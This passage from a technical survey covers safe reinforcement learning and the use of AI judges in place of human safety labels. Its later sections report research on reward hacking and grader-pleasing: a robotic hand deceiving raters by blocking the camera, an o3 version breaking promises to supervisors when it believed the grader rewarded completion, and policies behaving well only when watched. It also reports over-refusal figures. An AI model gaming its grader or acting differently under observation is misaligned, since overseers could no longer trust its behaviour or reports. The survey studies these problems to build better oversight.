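where p(τ) is the probability of the trajectory under the world model. A large λ keeps the clips realistic, while a small one allows stranger situations that may teach more but can be hard for a person to interpret.

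In one test, the agent had to reach a goal without entering a trap. It trained in the corner far from the trap, then started the test in the corner nearest to it. With ReQueST, the networks detected every unsafe state and the agent never entered the trap. Agents that learned from labels on real behaviour failed 75% of the time, because they had never encountered the trap in training. However, the task was designed so that training would miss the trap, and a program supplied the labels. The world model also learned from random actions, which would be dangerous on a pavement. ReQueST only penalises unsafe steps rather than enforcing a constraint.

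### ReQueST with real people in a 3D world

Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, replaced both the random actions and the simulated labeller with people. Their agent sees a 3D arena through a camera and has to collect three apples, one of them behind a gate. In one version of the task, the agent can fall off the edge of the arena.

Twenty contractors spent eight hours each exploring the arena while trying to stay safe. These 160 hours produced 15,000 trajectories for the world model. Judging imagined clips took another 10 hours. For each clip, the contractor drew a curve showing how well the agent was doing at each moment, rather than choosing a label. The curve was lowest whenever the agent got too close to the edge.

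| Agent | Apples collected, out of 3 | Falls |
|---|---|---|
| ReQueST | 2 | 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events than conventional learning |
| Conventional reinforcement learning | 3 | Over 900 before it learned to avoid the edge |
| Random actions | 1 | In about half of 100 test episodes |

All the falls during ReQueST's training were mistakes by the contractors as they explored. Rahtz and colleagues then removed every trajectory containing an unsafe event and repeated the whole process, including the human feedback. The resulting agent was about as safe as the original. Training did not require examples of falls, because people had marked the area near the edge as unsafe.

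Some dangers have no such warning zone. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor, where everything is fine until the grip opens. They suggest that a robot might learn by dropping plastic cups instead, but they did not test this.

The world model took most of the human time because it needed examples from all over the arena. Contractors were told to explore widely, vary their movements and view objects from many angles, not just collect apples. The model also had to stay accurate over long stretches, so its training compared predictions up to 150 steps ahead with what happened. Even so, apples flickered in and out of view, and long predictions sometimes became a jumble of colours. In a separate test with random trajectories, the model improved steadily with more data, but the gains seemed to level off at around 100,000 trajectories. Rahtz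 and colleagues suspect that the network's design was then the main limit. By contrast, the agent stopped benefiting from more human feedback after about 250 clips.

This is encouraging for annotation labour if one world model can serve many tasks. But Rahtz and colleagues trained a separate model for each of their six arenas, so the experiment doesn't show that a model trained in one environment would work in another. The models were also too inaccurate to verify an agent before deployment. The researchers chose settings for the reward network by running agents in the actual arena and comparing the results, which they acknowledge would not be possible in the real world.

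### Paying people to find failures

For text, people can write the dangerous cases themselves. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, trained a classifier to filter the output of a program that continues stories. It had to reject any sentence in which a character was injured, a harmless stand-in for a catastrophe. Like the Blocker, it learned from human labels and then ran without human help.

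The first classifier trained on 166,210 labelled story excerpts. Contractors then looked for injuries that it wrongly accepted, first unaided and later with software that suggested changes. The researchers added the results to the training data in three rounds:

| Added examples | Number |
|---|---|
| Written by people unaided | 1,492 |
| Automatic rewordings of these | 12,514 |
| Written with software help | 4,904 |

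More than 100 people supplied labels, though 25 of them did over 95% of the work.

The extra training made failures harder to find. The average search time rose from 13 to 26 minutes with the software, and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. But when the researchers used the software, they found more blatant failures than the contractors had, so the search time depends on who is searching as well as on the classifier.

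On 100,033 ordinary excerpts, the final classifier missed 2 of 2,447 injuries. The first classifier had also missed 2, so the added examples brought no measurable improvement on ordinary text. Much of both classifiers' reliability came from a very strict threshold, which also made them reject about a quarter of harmless sentences. These rejections hardly affected the quality of the stories, because the program could try another sentence, but a delivery robot that refused a quarter of its safe actions might be unable to get through a crowd.

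Ziegler and colleagues estimated that 2.2 in 100,000 accepted sentences would still contain an injury, with a 95% interval from 0 to 5.6. They warn that the true uncertainty is probably larger. Human error also matters when violations are this rare. Two people labelled each test excerpt, and they disagreed on 391 excerpts, almost 200 times the number of injuries the classifier missed. A third person had to decide those cases.

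At the estimated rate, a person reading accepted sentences at random would find one failure in about 45,000. At five seconds per sentence, that would take 63 hours, compared with 26 minutes for a deliberate search. Searching is therefore a much faster way to collect training examples, but it doesn't show how common the failures are.

### Why hard cases need reweighting

The contractors' software accepted an example only if the classifier got it wrong, so the classifier's failure rate on those examples was necessarily 100%. Less extreme selection also distorts the failure rate. Suppose one delivery in 1,000 passes a school gate at closing time. A tester runs 500 trials at school gates and 500 elsewhere, and sees 10 violations, all at the gates. The raw violation rate is 1%, but the test included school gates 500 times as often as ordinary work does.

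To correct for this, the tester multiplies each violation by a weight:

weight = probability of the case in normal use / probability of the case in the test.

A school-gate trial has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, and any other trial has a weight of 0.999/0.5 = 1.998. The estimated violation rate is then 10 × 0.002 / 1,000, or 2 in 100,000 deliveries.

This estimate is fragile because a single violation away from the gates would have added 1.998/1,000, or about 0.2%, making the total roughly 100 times as high. By the rule of three, 500 trials there without a violation cannot rule out a rate of 0.6%. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem under-coverage. If the chosen cases seldom include a kind of failure that matters in normal use, that failure's weight becomes so large that the estimate can break down.

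Reweighting works well when the tester knows where the failures are. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) used weaker versions of an agent to learn which situations were dangerous, then concentrated the tests there. In simulated driving and humanoid control, testing took minutes to hours instead of days, and the estimated failure rates remained unbiased.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, applied reweighting to language models. They first showed why one answer per request is not enough. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when asked once, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when asked 10,000 times. A program judged all of these answers, over 3 million in total, which is about as many as are needed to bound a failure rate at one in a million.

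To reduce this number, they altered the model so that it gave harmful answers more often, then weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to produce it. This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than ordinary sampling to produce matching estimates. With 500 answers, they could estimate a probability of harm of around one in 10,000, whereas 500 harmless answers from the original model would only show that the probability was below 0.6%.

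Later work tries to make such estimates more reliable. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, warn that existing methods can be biased or wrongly return zero for the rarest failures. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model, not the altered one, and devote more of their sampling to partial answers that seem to be heading for a failure.

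### Forecasting failures from smaller samples

Each of these estimates applies to one fixed question. Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewording could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude, so a developer also has to consider questions nobody has tried. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the risk from such questions by extrapolating from the riskiest ones in a small test.

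They first measure the probability p that each question leads to the unwanted behaviour, which can be far below 1% without being zero. They then look at how the highest p grows with the number of questions. In many cases −log p falls as a power of that number, so it shrinks by the same factor each time the number grows tenfold. In this invented example, it halves:

| Number of questions | Highest probability of failure | Source |
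|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 | Forecast |

A test of 1,000 questions with one answer each would almost certainly look clean, yet the trend predicts a serious problem at 100,000.

Jones and colleagues fitted the trend to the ten riskiest questions in each test. When they used 900 questions to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about dangerous chemical and biological information were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test sizes they tried, 72% were. The average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude), so some misses were very large. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model.

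The forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in scale, and the new questions came from the same source as the test questions. Jones and colleagues did not study distribution shift, and they note that people trying to misuse a model may adapt their questions to it.

The method needs little human labour with a language model, because a program can send the model the same question thousands of times or read the probability of an answer directly from it. A delivery robot never meets exactly the same crowd twice, so engineers would have to replay a situation in a simulator or a world model to measure the robot's chance of failure in it. The accuracy of the forecast would then be limited by how realistically the simulated pedestrians behave.

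## Written rules and AI judges in place of human labels

Angell and colleagues could test a language model millions of times because a program judged its answers instead of a person. An AI judge is a model that gives the safety labels or comparisons a human would otherwise give. If the judge is accurate, the amount of human labelling does not have to grow with the agent's experience. People instead write the rules the judge applies and check its judgments.

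### Why people become the bottleneck

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) used the term "scalable oversight" for the problem of supervising an agent well when human time and attention are limited. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike et al., 2018) proposed training agents to help people evaluate other agents. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) separated the problems that better practice can reduce from those that it cannot.

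Carelessness belongs to the first group. Labellers get tired, hurry when their employer pays per example, and sometimes have a chatbot do the work. They may also not see enough to judge correctly. In one experiment that Casper and colleagues describe, people judged a robotic hand from two-dimensional images, and the hand learned to move between the camera and the object because this made it look as if it were grasping the object. A second camera might have shown that it wasn't.

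Lack of competence is harder to fix. In another experiment they cite, people with unlimited time missed more than half of the critical errors in summaries written by a model. An answer that sounds confident can also mislead people, and training on their approval then rewards the model for sounding confident.

A single person's answer is unreliable even on easy questions. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) had four people answer each of 315 elementary questions about text and images. Individual answers were right 80.3% of the time, and a reviewer attributed almost all the errors to the people rather than to faulty questions. The final test has 136 questions, each solved by at least three of the four people, and 90.8% of individual answers to these were right. If errors were independent, a majority vote among three people would cut a 9.2% error rate to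 2.4%, but would take three times the labour.

People agree even less when they rate quality on a scale. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) used six sets of essays, answers and dialogues that several people had rated. An individual rater matched the rounded average of the others' ratings between 51% and 73% of the time.

Longer tasks take more time to label. A person can give 720 labels an hour if each takes five seconds, but only two if each requires half an hour of reading an agent's work. Casper and colleagues point out that a fixed budget therefore forces a choice between good feedback and long examples.

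### Safe RLHF: human labels for a language model

Safe RLHF is the clearest example of constrained training on human labels outside robotics. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) The user's request is the state and the model's answer is the action. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Safe RLHF*, started from Alpaca-7B, a small open model, and repeated these steps three times:

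1. The current model writes three to six answers to each request.
2. A crowdworker labels each answer safe or unsafe. It is safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence, privacy and self-harm.
3. The worker compares pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.
4. A reward model learns from the helpfulness comparisons, and a cost model learns from the harmlessness comparisons and the safety labels.
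5. Lagrangian training maximises the reward while limiting the average cost.

From the second round onwards, researchers also wrote requests designed to provoke harmful answers.

Asking about helpfulness and safety separately made the workers agree more often. They agreed 69% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, compared with 61.65% when they gave one overall preference. To give a single verdict on a clear, well-organised guide to a crime, a worker has to weigh its quality against its harm, and people weigh these differently.

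The cost model needs the safety labels because comparisons do not supply a threshold. For a pair in which y₁ is the more harmful answer, training minimises

−log σ(C(y₁) − C(y₂)) − log σ(s₁C(y₁)) − log σ(s₂C(y₂)),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)), C is the cost, and s is +1 for an unsafe answer and −1 for a safe one. The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry comparison. The other two push unsafe answers above zero and safe ones below it, as PbCRL does for robots. A cost model trained on the first round's comparisons alone told safe answers from unsafe ones with 55.4% accuracy. With the labels, accuracy was 95.6%.

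Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to have a cost of at most zero, but they found this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning. They limited the average cost instead, which means individual answers can still exceed zero. They also tried seven fixed penalty weights from 0.01 to 100, and none balanced helpfulness and harmlessness as well as the adjustable multiplier.

The workers labelled about 95,000 pairs over the three rounds:

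| Round | Pairs | Both safe | One safe, one unsafe | Both unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31,335 | 12,811 | 4,837 | 13,687 |
| 2 | 30,523 | 18,786 | 5,398 | 6,339 |
| 3 | 33,300 | 27,639 | 3,688 | 1,973 |

At a minute per pair, the labelling would take almost 1,600 hours, or about 23 hours for each of the 70 annotators. The researchers also rechecked at least a tenth of every batch. The share of pairs containing an unsafe answer fell from 59% to 17%, even with the provocative requests added. As with the Blocker, labellers see fewer examples of harm per hour as the model becomes safer.

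On a separate set of test requests, workers judged 53.08% of the original model's answers harmful, compared with 2.45% after the third round. The final model was also more helpful. One harmful answer in 41 is still a high rate for a hard constraint, although many of the requests were deliberately difficult.

### What a high-confidence guarantee covers

Safe RLHF gives no assurance that the finished model meets its limit on new requests. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a test before release. They set some requests aside, train the model under a stricter limit than necessary, and then calculate its average cost on the requests set aside. The model passes only if

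average cost + t × s/√m ≤ 0,

where s is the standard deviation of the costs, m is the number of requests, and t depends on the chosen confidence. If it fails, the algorithm returns no model and the developer can keep the old one.

Suppose the average cost is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 10. At 90% confidence, t is about 1.3. With 100 requests, the left-hand side is 0.8 and the model fails. With 4,000, it is −0.3 and the model passes. A small sample therefore blocks the model's release rather than giving false assurance that it is safe.

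The cost model does the scoring, so the test needs no new human labels, but the guarantee covers only the cost model's average score. If the cost model scores a veiled threat as harmless, the test misses it. The guarantee also assumes that users keep making the same kinds of request. In 30 trials with a permitted failure rate of 10%, the method never returned an unsafe model. This puts the true failure rate below about 9.5% with 95% confidence, which is barely enough to confirm the 10% limit.

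Collecting feedback can be risky because some algorithms run slightly altered policies to see which changes people prefer. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proves that, with high probability, these trial policies are themselves safe. The method protects users but still relies on people to judge whether answers are harmless.

### Constitutional AI: principles instead of labels

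Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, replaced the human verdicts on harm with a model's verdicts, guided by written principles. Their method at Anthropic had two stages. In the first, a model corrects its own answers:

1. A model trained only to be helpful answers a request designed to elicit harm.
2. The same model criticises its answer according to a principle drawn at random from a list of 16, and then rewrites it.
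3. It repeats this until there are four revisions.
4. A fresh model trains on the revisions, together with ordinary helpful answers.

In the second stage, AI feedback takes the place of human comparisons:

1. The model from the first stage writes two answers to each harmful request.
2. An AI judge reads both with a randomly drawn principle, such as choosing the answer that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely give.
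3. The judge's probabilities for the two answers become the label. If it favours the first by 80% to 20%, training uses those numbers and not a simple win.
4. A preference model learns from these labels and from human comparisons of helpfulness, and then supplies the reward for reinforcement learning.

The phrase "without human labels" applies only to the comparisons of harm. The AI judge supplied 182,831 of these, which would have taken people about 3,000 hours at a minute each. People still supplied 135,296 comparisons of helpfulness and wrote 42,496 of the harmful requests.

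Crowdworkers found the resulting assistant less harmful than one trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. The comparison was not quite even, because the earlier human labels had rewarded dodging the question, while Bai and colleagues told these crowdworkers to prefer answers that explained an objection.

Too much training against the AI labels made the assistant harsh, or led it to add stock reassurance to most of its answers to harmful requests. Bai and colleagues reduced these problems by rewriting some principles, using many principles instead of one, and softening overconfident labels. Each fix required a person to read the answers and notice the problem.

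Constitutional AI also combines helpfulness and harmlessness in one score, so it has no cost threshold. Training a separate cost model on the AI labels would combine Constitutional AI's labeller with Safe RLHF's constraint.

### Breaking a policy into yes-or-no questions

A principle such as "choose the less harmful answer" leaves the AI judge to decide what harm is. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, used narrower questions at OpenAI. Does the answer refuse? Does it apologise briefly? Does it criticise the user? A language model estimates the probability φ_i that each statement is true, and the reward becomes

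R_total = R_helpful + Σ w_i φ_i,

where the weights w_i come from examples that the written rules have already ranked. Suppose a request calls for a refusal, and the weights are 2 for an apology, −3 for criticising the user and −8 for forbidden content. A refusal with probabilities of 0.9, 0.1 and 0 scores 1.5. An answer that almost certainly contains forbidden content scores nearly −8. These are penalties with fixed weights, so a sufficiently helpful forbidden answer could in principle still win.

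Researchers labelled 518 answers by hand to tune the questions, and software generated the rest of the data. The table compares how people judged three versions of a large model.

| Training | Answers without unsafe content | Permitted requests not refused | Combined score (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| With human safety labels | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| With written rules and an AI judge | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

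The AI-judged model had the best combined score (F1), but it gave more unsafe answers than the model trained on human labels. F1 weights unnecessary refusals and unsafe answers equally, whereas a safety constraint must hold even when breaking it would make the model more helpful. By that standard, the model trained on human labels did better. Human labels had no cost advantage, though, because a smaller model trained on only 518 human-labelled answers did slightly worse on both measures than its AI-judged counterpart.

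The first model trained on the human labels refused every permitted request in the test, because the data contained too few examples of bad refusals. Some workers also favoured answers that gave an American suicide hotline, which is useless to people elsewhere. Correcting human labels may mean labelling the data again, whereas correcting written rules means editing a question and refitting the weights, which takes a couple of minutes on a laptop.

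The judge's accuracy depended heavily on its size, averaging 43.8% on the yes-or-no questions for the smallest model tried and 93.6% for the largest. The 93.6% is probably an overestimate, since Mu and colleagues measured it on the same 518 answers they had used to tune the questions.

Rao and Callison-Burch describe how the same approach is used now, with language models checking answers against a list of criteria to score benchmarks and provide training rewards. Anthropic's classifier for Claude Code also applies written rules. Rao and Callison-Burch needed 5,003 verdicts, which would have taken one person about 42 hours at 30 seconds each. Jev, a classifier built for such judgments, took 29 seconds and cost six cents. Three general language models took between 14 minutes and 1.75 hours and cost between $2 and $20.

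### Constraints in words, and judges that must see

A written rule can also constrain an agent directly. Some methods use a language model to turn a rule such as "do not reveal private data" into a cost function. Chua, Wang and Yao (2025), in *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents*, instead infer a reward and several cost functions from good and bad examples, such as a polite answer and an insulting one. They then train the agent under the inferred costs, with special emphasis on the worst runs. In a text-based navigation game, the agent broke its constraints less often after the danger zones moved. This was a proof of concept, and somebody still has to provide the bad examples.

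A vision-language model, which takes both images and text, could apply the delivery robot's rule "do not pass within a metre of a child". The engineer gives the model the rule and a few frames per second from the recordings, and it labels each step safe or unsafe. The engineer then trains a cost function on these labels. A model could supply the millions of single-step labels that RLSF needed, with no human reviewing the steps. But the accuracy of the labels depends on how well the model recognises what is in the images.

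Kelly and colleagues tested 18 recent models on 544 elementary questions in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, compared with 90.8% for individual people, even though the selection favoured people because at least one earlier model had failed each question. When a model had to answer all four variants correctly four times each, the five best averaged only 85.8%. An AI judge has to be consistent in this way, because reinforcement learning will train the agent to exploit any variant the judge gets wrong.

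Of the remaining wrong answers, 73% came from misperceiving an image. Misjudging a position, direction or path accounted for 31%, and miscounting objects for 23%. Partly hidden objects were also a recurring cause. A robot's overseer has to get these things right, for example when a child steps out from behind a parked van.

Extra computation helped little on vision tasks. Reducing the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon lowered its consistency by 42.4 points on mathematical and symbolic tasks but by only 3.1 on vision. More reasoning can correct an arithmetic mistake but cannot recover a visual detail that the model missed.

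Other tests also suggest that perception is a weak point. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), perception accounted for 53% of 8,573 failed attempts at intuitive visual reasoning. For 16% of the 2,876 questions in *HumanSightBench* (2026), none of the eight models gave a correct answer in any of three attempts, and for counting questions the share was 62%. Adding more judges of the same kind would not have solved those questions. None of these benchmarks measures how well a model labels a robot's safety, so a designer would have to test the judge on recordings from the robot's own cameras.

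### The human work that remains

Replacing human verdicts leaves several kinds of human work. The table lists the work on safety alone.

| Method | Human work on safety | Automated work |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | About 95,000 labelled pairs, and requests written to provoke harm | Scoring during training |
| Constitutional AI | 16 principles and 42,496 harmful requests | 182,831 comparisons |
| Rule-based rewards | Detailed policies, yes-or-no questions and 518 labelled answers | About 27,000 synthetic answers, ranked by the rules |

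Counting only labels makes the rules seem to need almost no human work, because it omits the work of agreeing on them. Mu and colleagues started with a finished policy that defined which requests were unsafe and how to respond to each, and their study did not cover agreeing on one. Bai and colleagues chose their principles informally and thought a wider group should redo them. For the robot, someone has to decide whether "too close" means one metre or two, and whether it depends on speed. People can avoid that argument by writing a vague rule, but the AI judge then makes the decision, possibly without anyone noticing.

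Hard cases need experts, though they may only have to label a few hundred examples. *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (Google Research, 2025) describes training a classifier to find advertisements that break Google's policies. A language model first sorts the advertisements. Software then finds pairs that are very similar but received different verdicts, and experts label those. This cut the training data from 100,000 examples to fewer than 500 and improved agreement with the experts by up to 65%. However, if the model gives the same wrong verdict on all the hard cases, no such pair appears and no expert sees the mistake.

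### Judges that share each other's mistakes

Confident mistakes would matter less if different models made different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

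A judge gives inflated scores when it makes the same mistakes as the model it grades, because it marks those mistakes correct. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company. If a robot's policy and its judge both use an image model that overlooks children in grey coats, the robot can pass too close to such a child and the judge will mark the step safe.

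Rao and Callison-Burch found the same pattern among judges. When Jev was most confident and wrong, the language models gave the same verdict 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. Passing Jev's uncertain cases to a language model improved accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge, even with the best possible threshold chosen in hindsight.

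Some of these "errors" may be differences in convention. Most of the judges gave lower ratings than the human raters did, and the raters may have followed unwritten habits. Differences in convention can explain disagreement over the quality of an essay, which people also disagree about, but not over whether a robot touched someone.

AI judges also have difficulty with expert work. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) found that automatic grades for answers to a Polish legal examination differed substantially from the examiners' marks. The models tested are now old, but qualified human judges are scarce for this kind of work, and an AI judge would save the most there.

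### Learning to please the judge

Training against a judge can also change what the agent learns. A policy earns the same reward whether it follows the designer's intention or predicts what the judge will approve of, as long as the two coincide. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell these apart:

1. Write two sets of invented documents. One set describes a grader that rewards finishing the task and developers who value honesty. The other reverses the two.
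2. Train one copy of the model on each set, so that the copies have opposite beliefs about the grader.
3. Give both copies a task that they can finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.
4. Compare how often each copy breaks it.

They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in one reinforcement learning run, which included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Breaks the promise if the grader rewards finishing | Breaks it if the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
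|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended mostly on what it believed the grader wanted. On 14 coding tests, the model also became more likely to side with the grader during training, while its preferences between other authorities changed little. Training another open model to cheat on tests increased its average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 points.

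In constrained training, a low cost from the judge may therefore show only that the policy has learned what the judge penalises. More varied training situations may not help, since a policy that correctly predicts the judge in the new situations gets full reward there too. Human judges face the same problem, as the robotic hand showed. It is more pressing with an AI judge, which can grade millions of runs and so gives the policy far more chances to find the judge's weaknesses. Safety training might reduce the effect, but these experiments do not test that.

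### Auditing the judge

The most direct way to answer these objections is to check a sample of the judge's verdicts against fresh human labels. Kim and colleagues recommend this check for every pairing of judge and model, because the errors depend on both. It therefore has to be repeated whenever the policy is retrained. If people check 300 verdicts of "safe" and find no mistakes, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that no more than about 1% of such verdicts are wrong. At 30 seconds per verdict, this takes 2.5 hours, or 250 hours for 100 rounds of retraining. Lowering the limit to one in 10,000 would require checking 30,000 verdicts, which takes 250 hours per round.

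The sample that people review has to be random. *SAFETY SENTRY* checked its training data by reviewing only the cases on which two judges disagreed, which takes less work but misses the errors they share. The language models repeated 96% of Jev's most confident errors, so a person who reviewed only the disagreements between Jev and one of them would have seen about 4% of those errors.

A check of an AI safety judge also has to include the behaviour it accepts, because that is where any missed violations would be. Kelly and colleagues had a second company's model review the answers that their AI grader had marked wrong, and it found only 3% of them possibly correct. This suggests that the grader raised few false alarms, but the review did not measure how many wrong answers the grader accepted.

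People and models together could do better than either alone, because they tend to miss different things. *HumanVQA* (2026) compared them on questions about images. Gemini 3.8 Flash missed 28 questions that people got right, while each model tested correctly answered between 32 and 71 questions that people missed. At least half of the participants gave wrong answers to each of 18 questions that all eleven strong models got right. A model could point out a detail that a human reviewer had overlooked, and the reviewer could catch some of the model's mistakes. *HumanVQA* did not test people and models working together, and a reviewer who accepted the model's suggestions without checking them would also accept its errors.

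A policy that has learned to get high scores from its grader may behave well whenever a situation resembles a test, so even a perfect reviewer may be checking behaviour that isn't typical of the robot. The audited recordings should therefore come from ordinary deliveries, and the robot should not be able to observe any difference between those deliveries and the rest.
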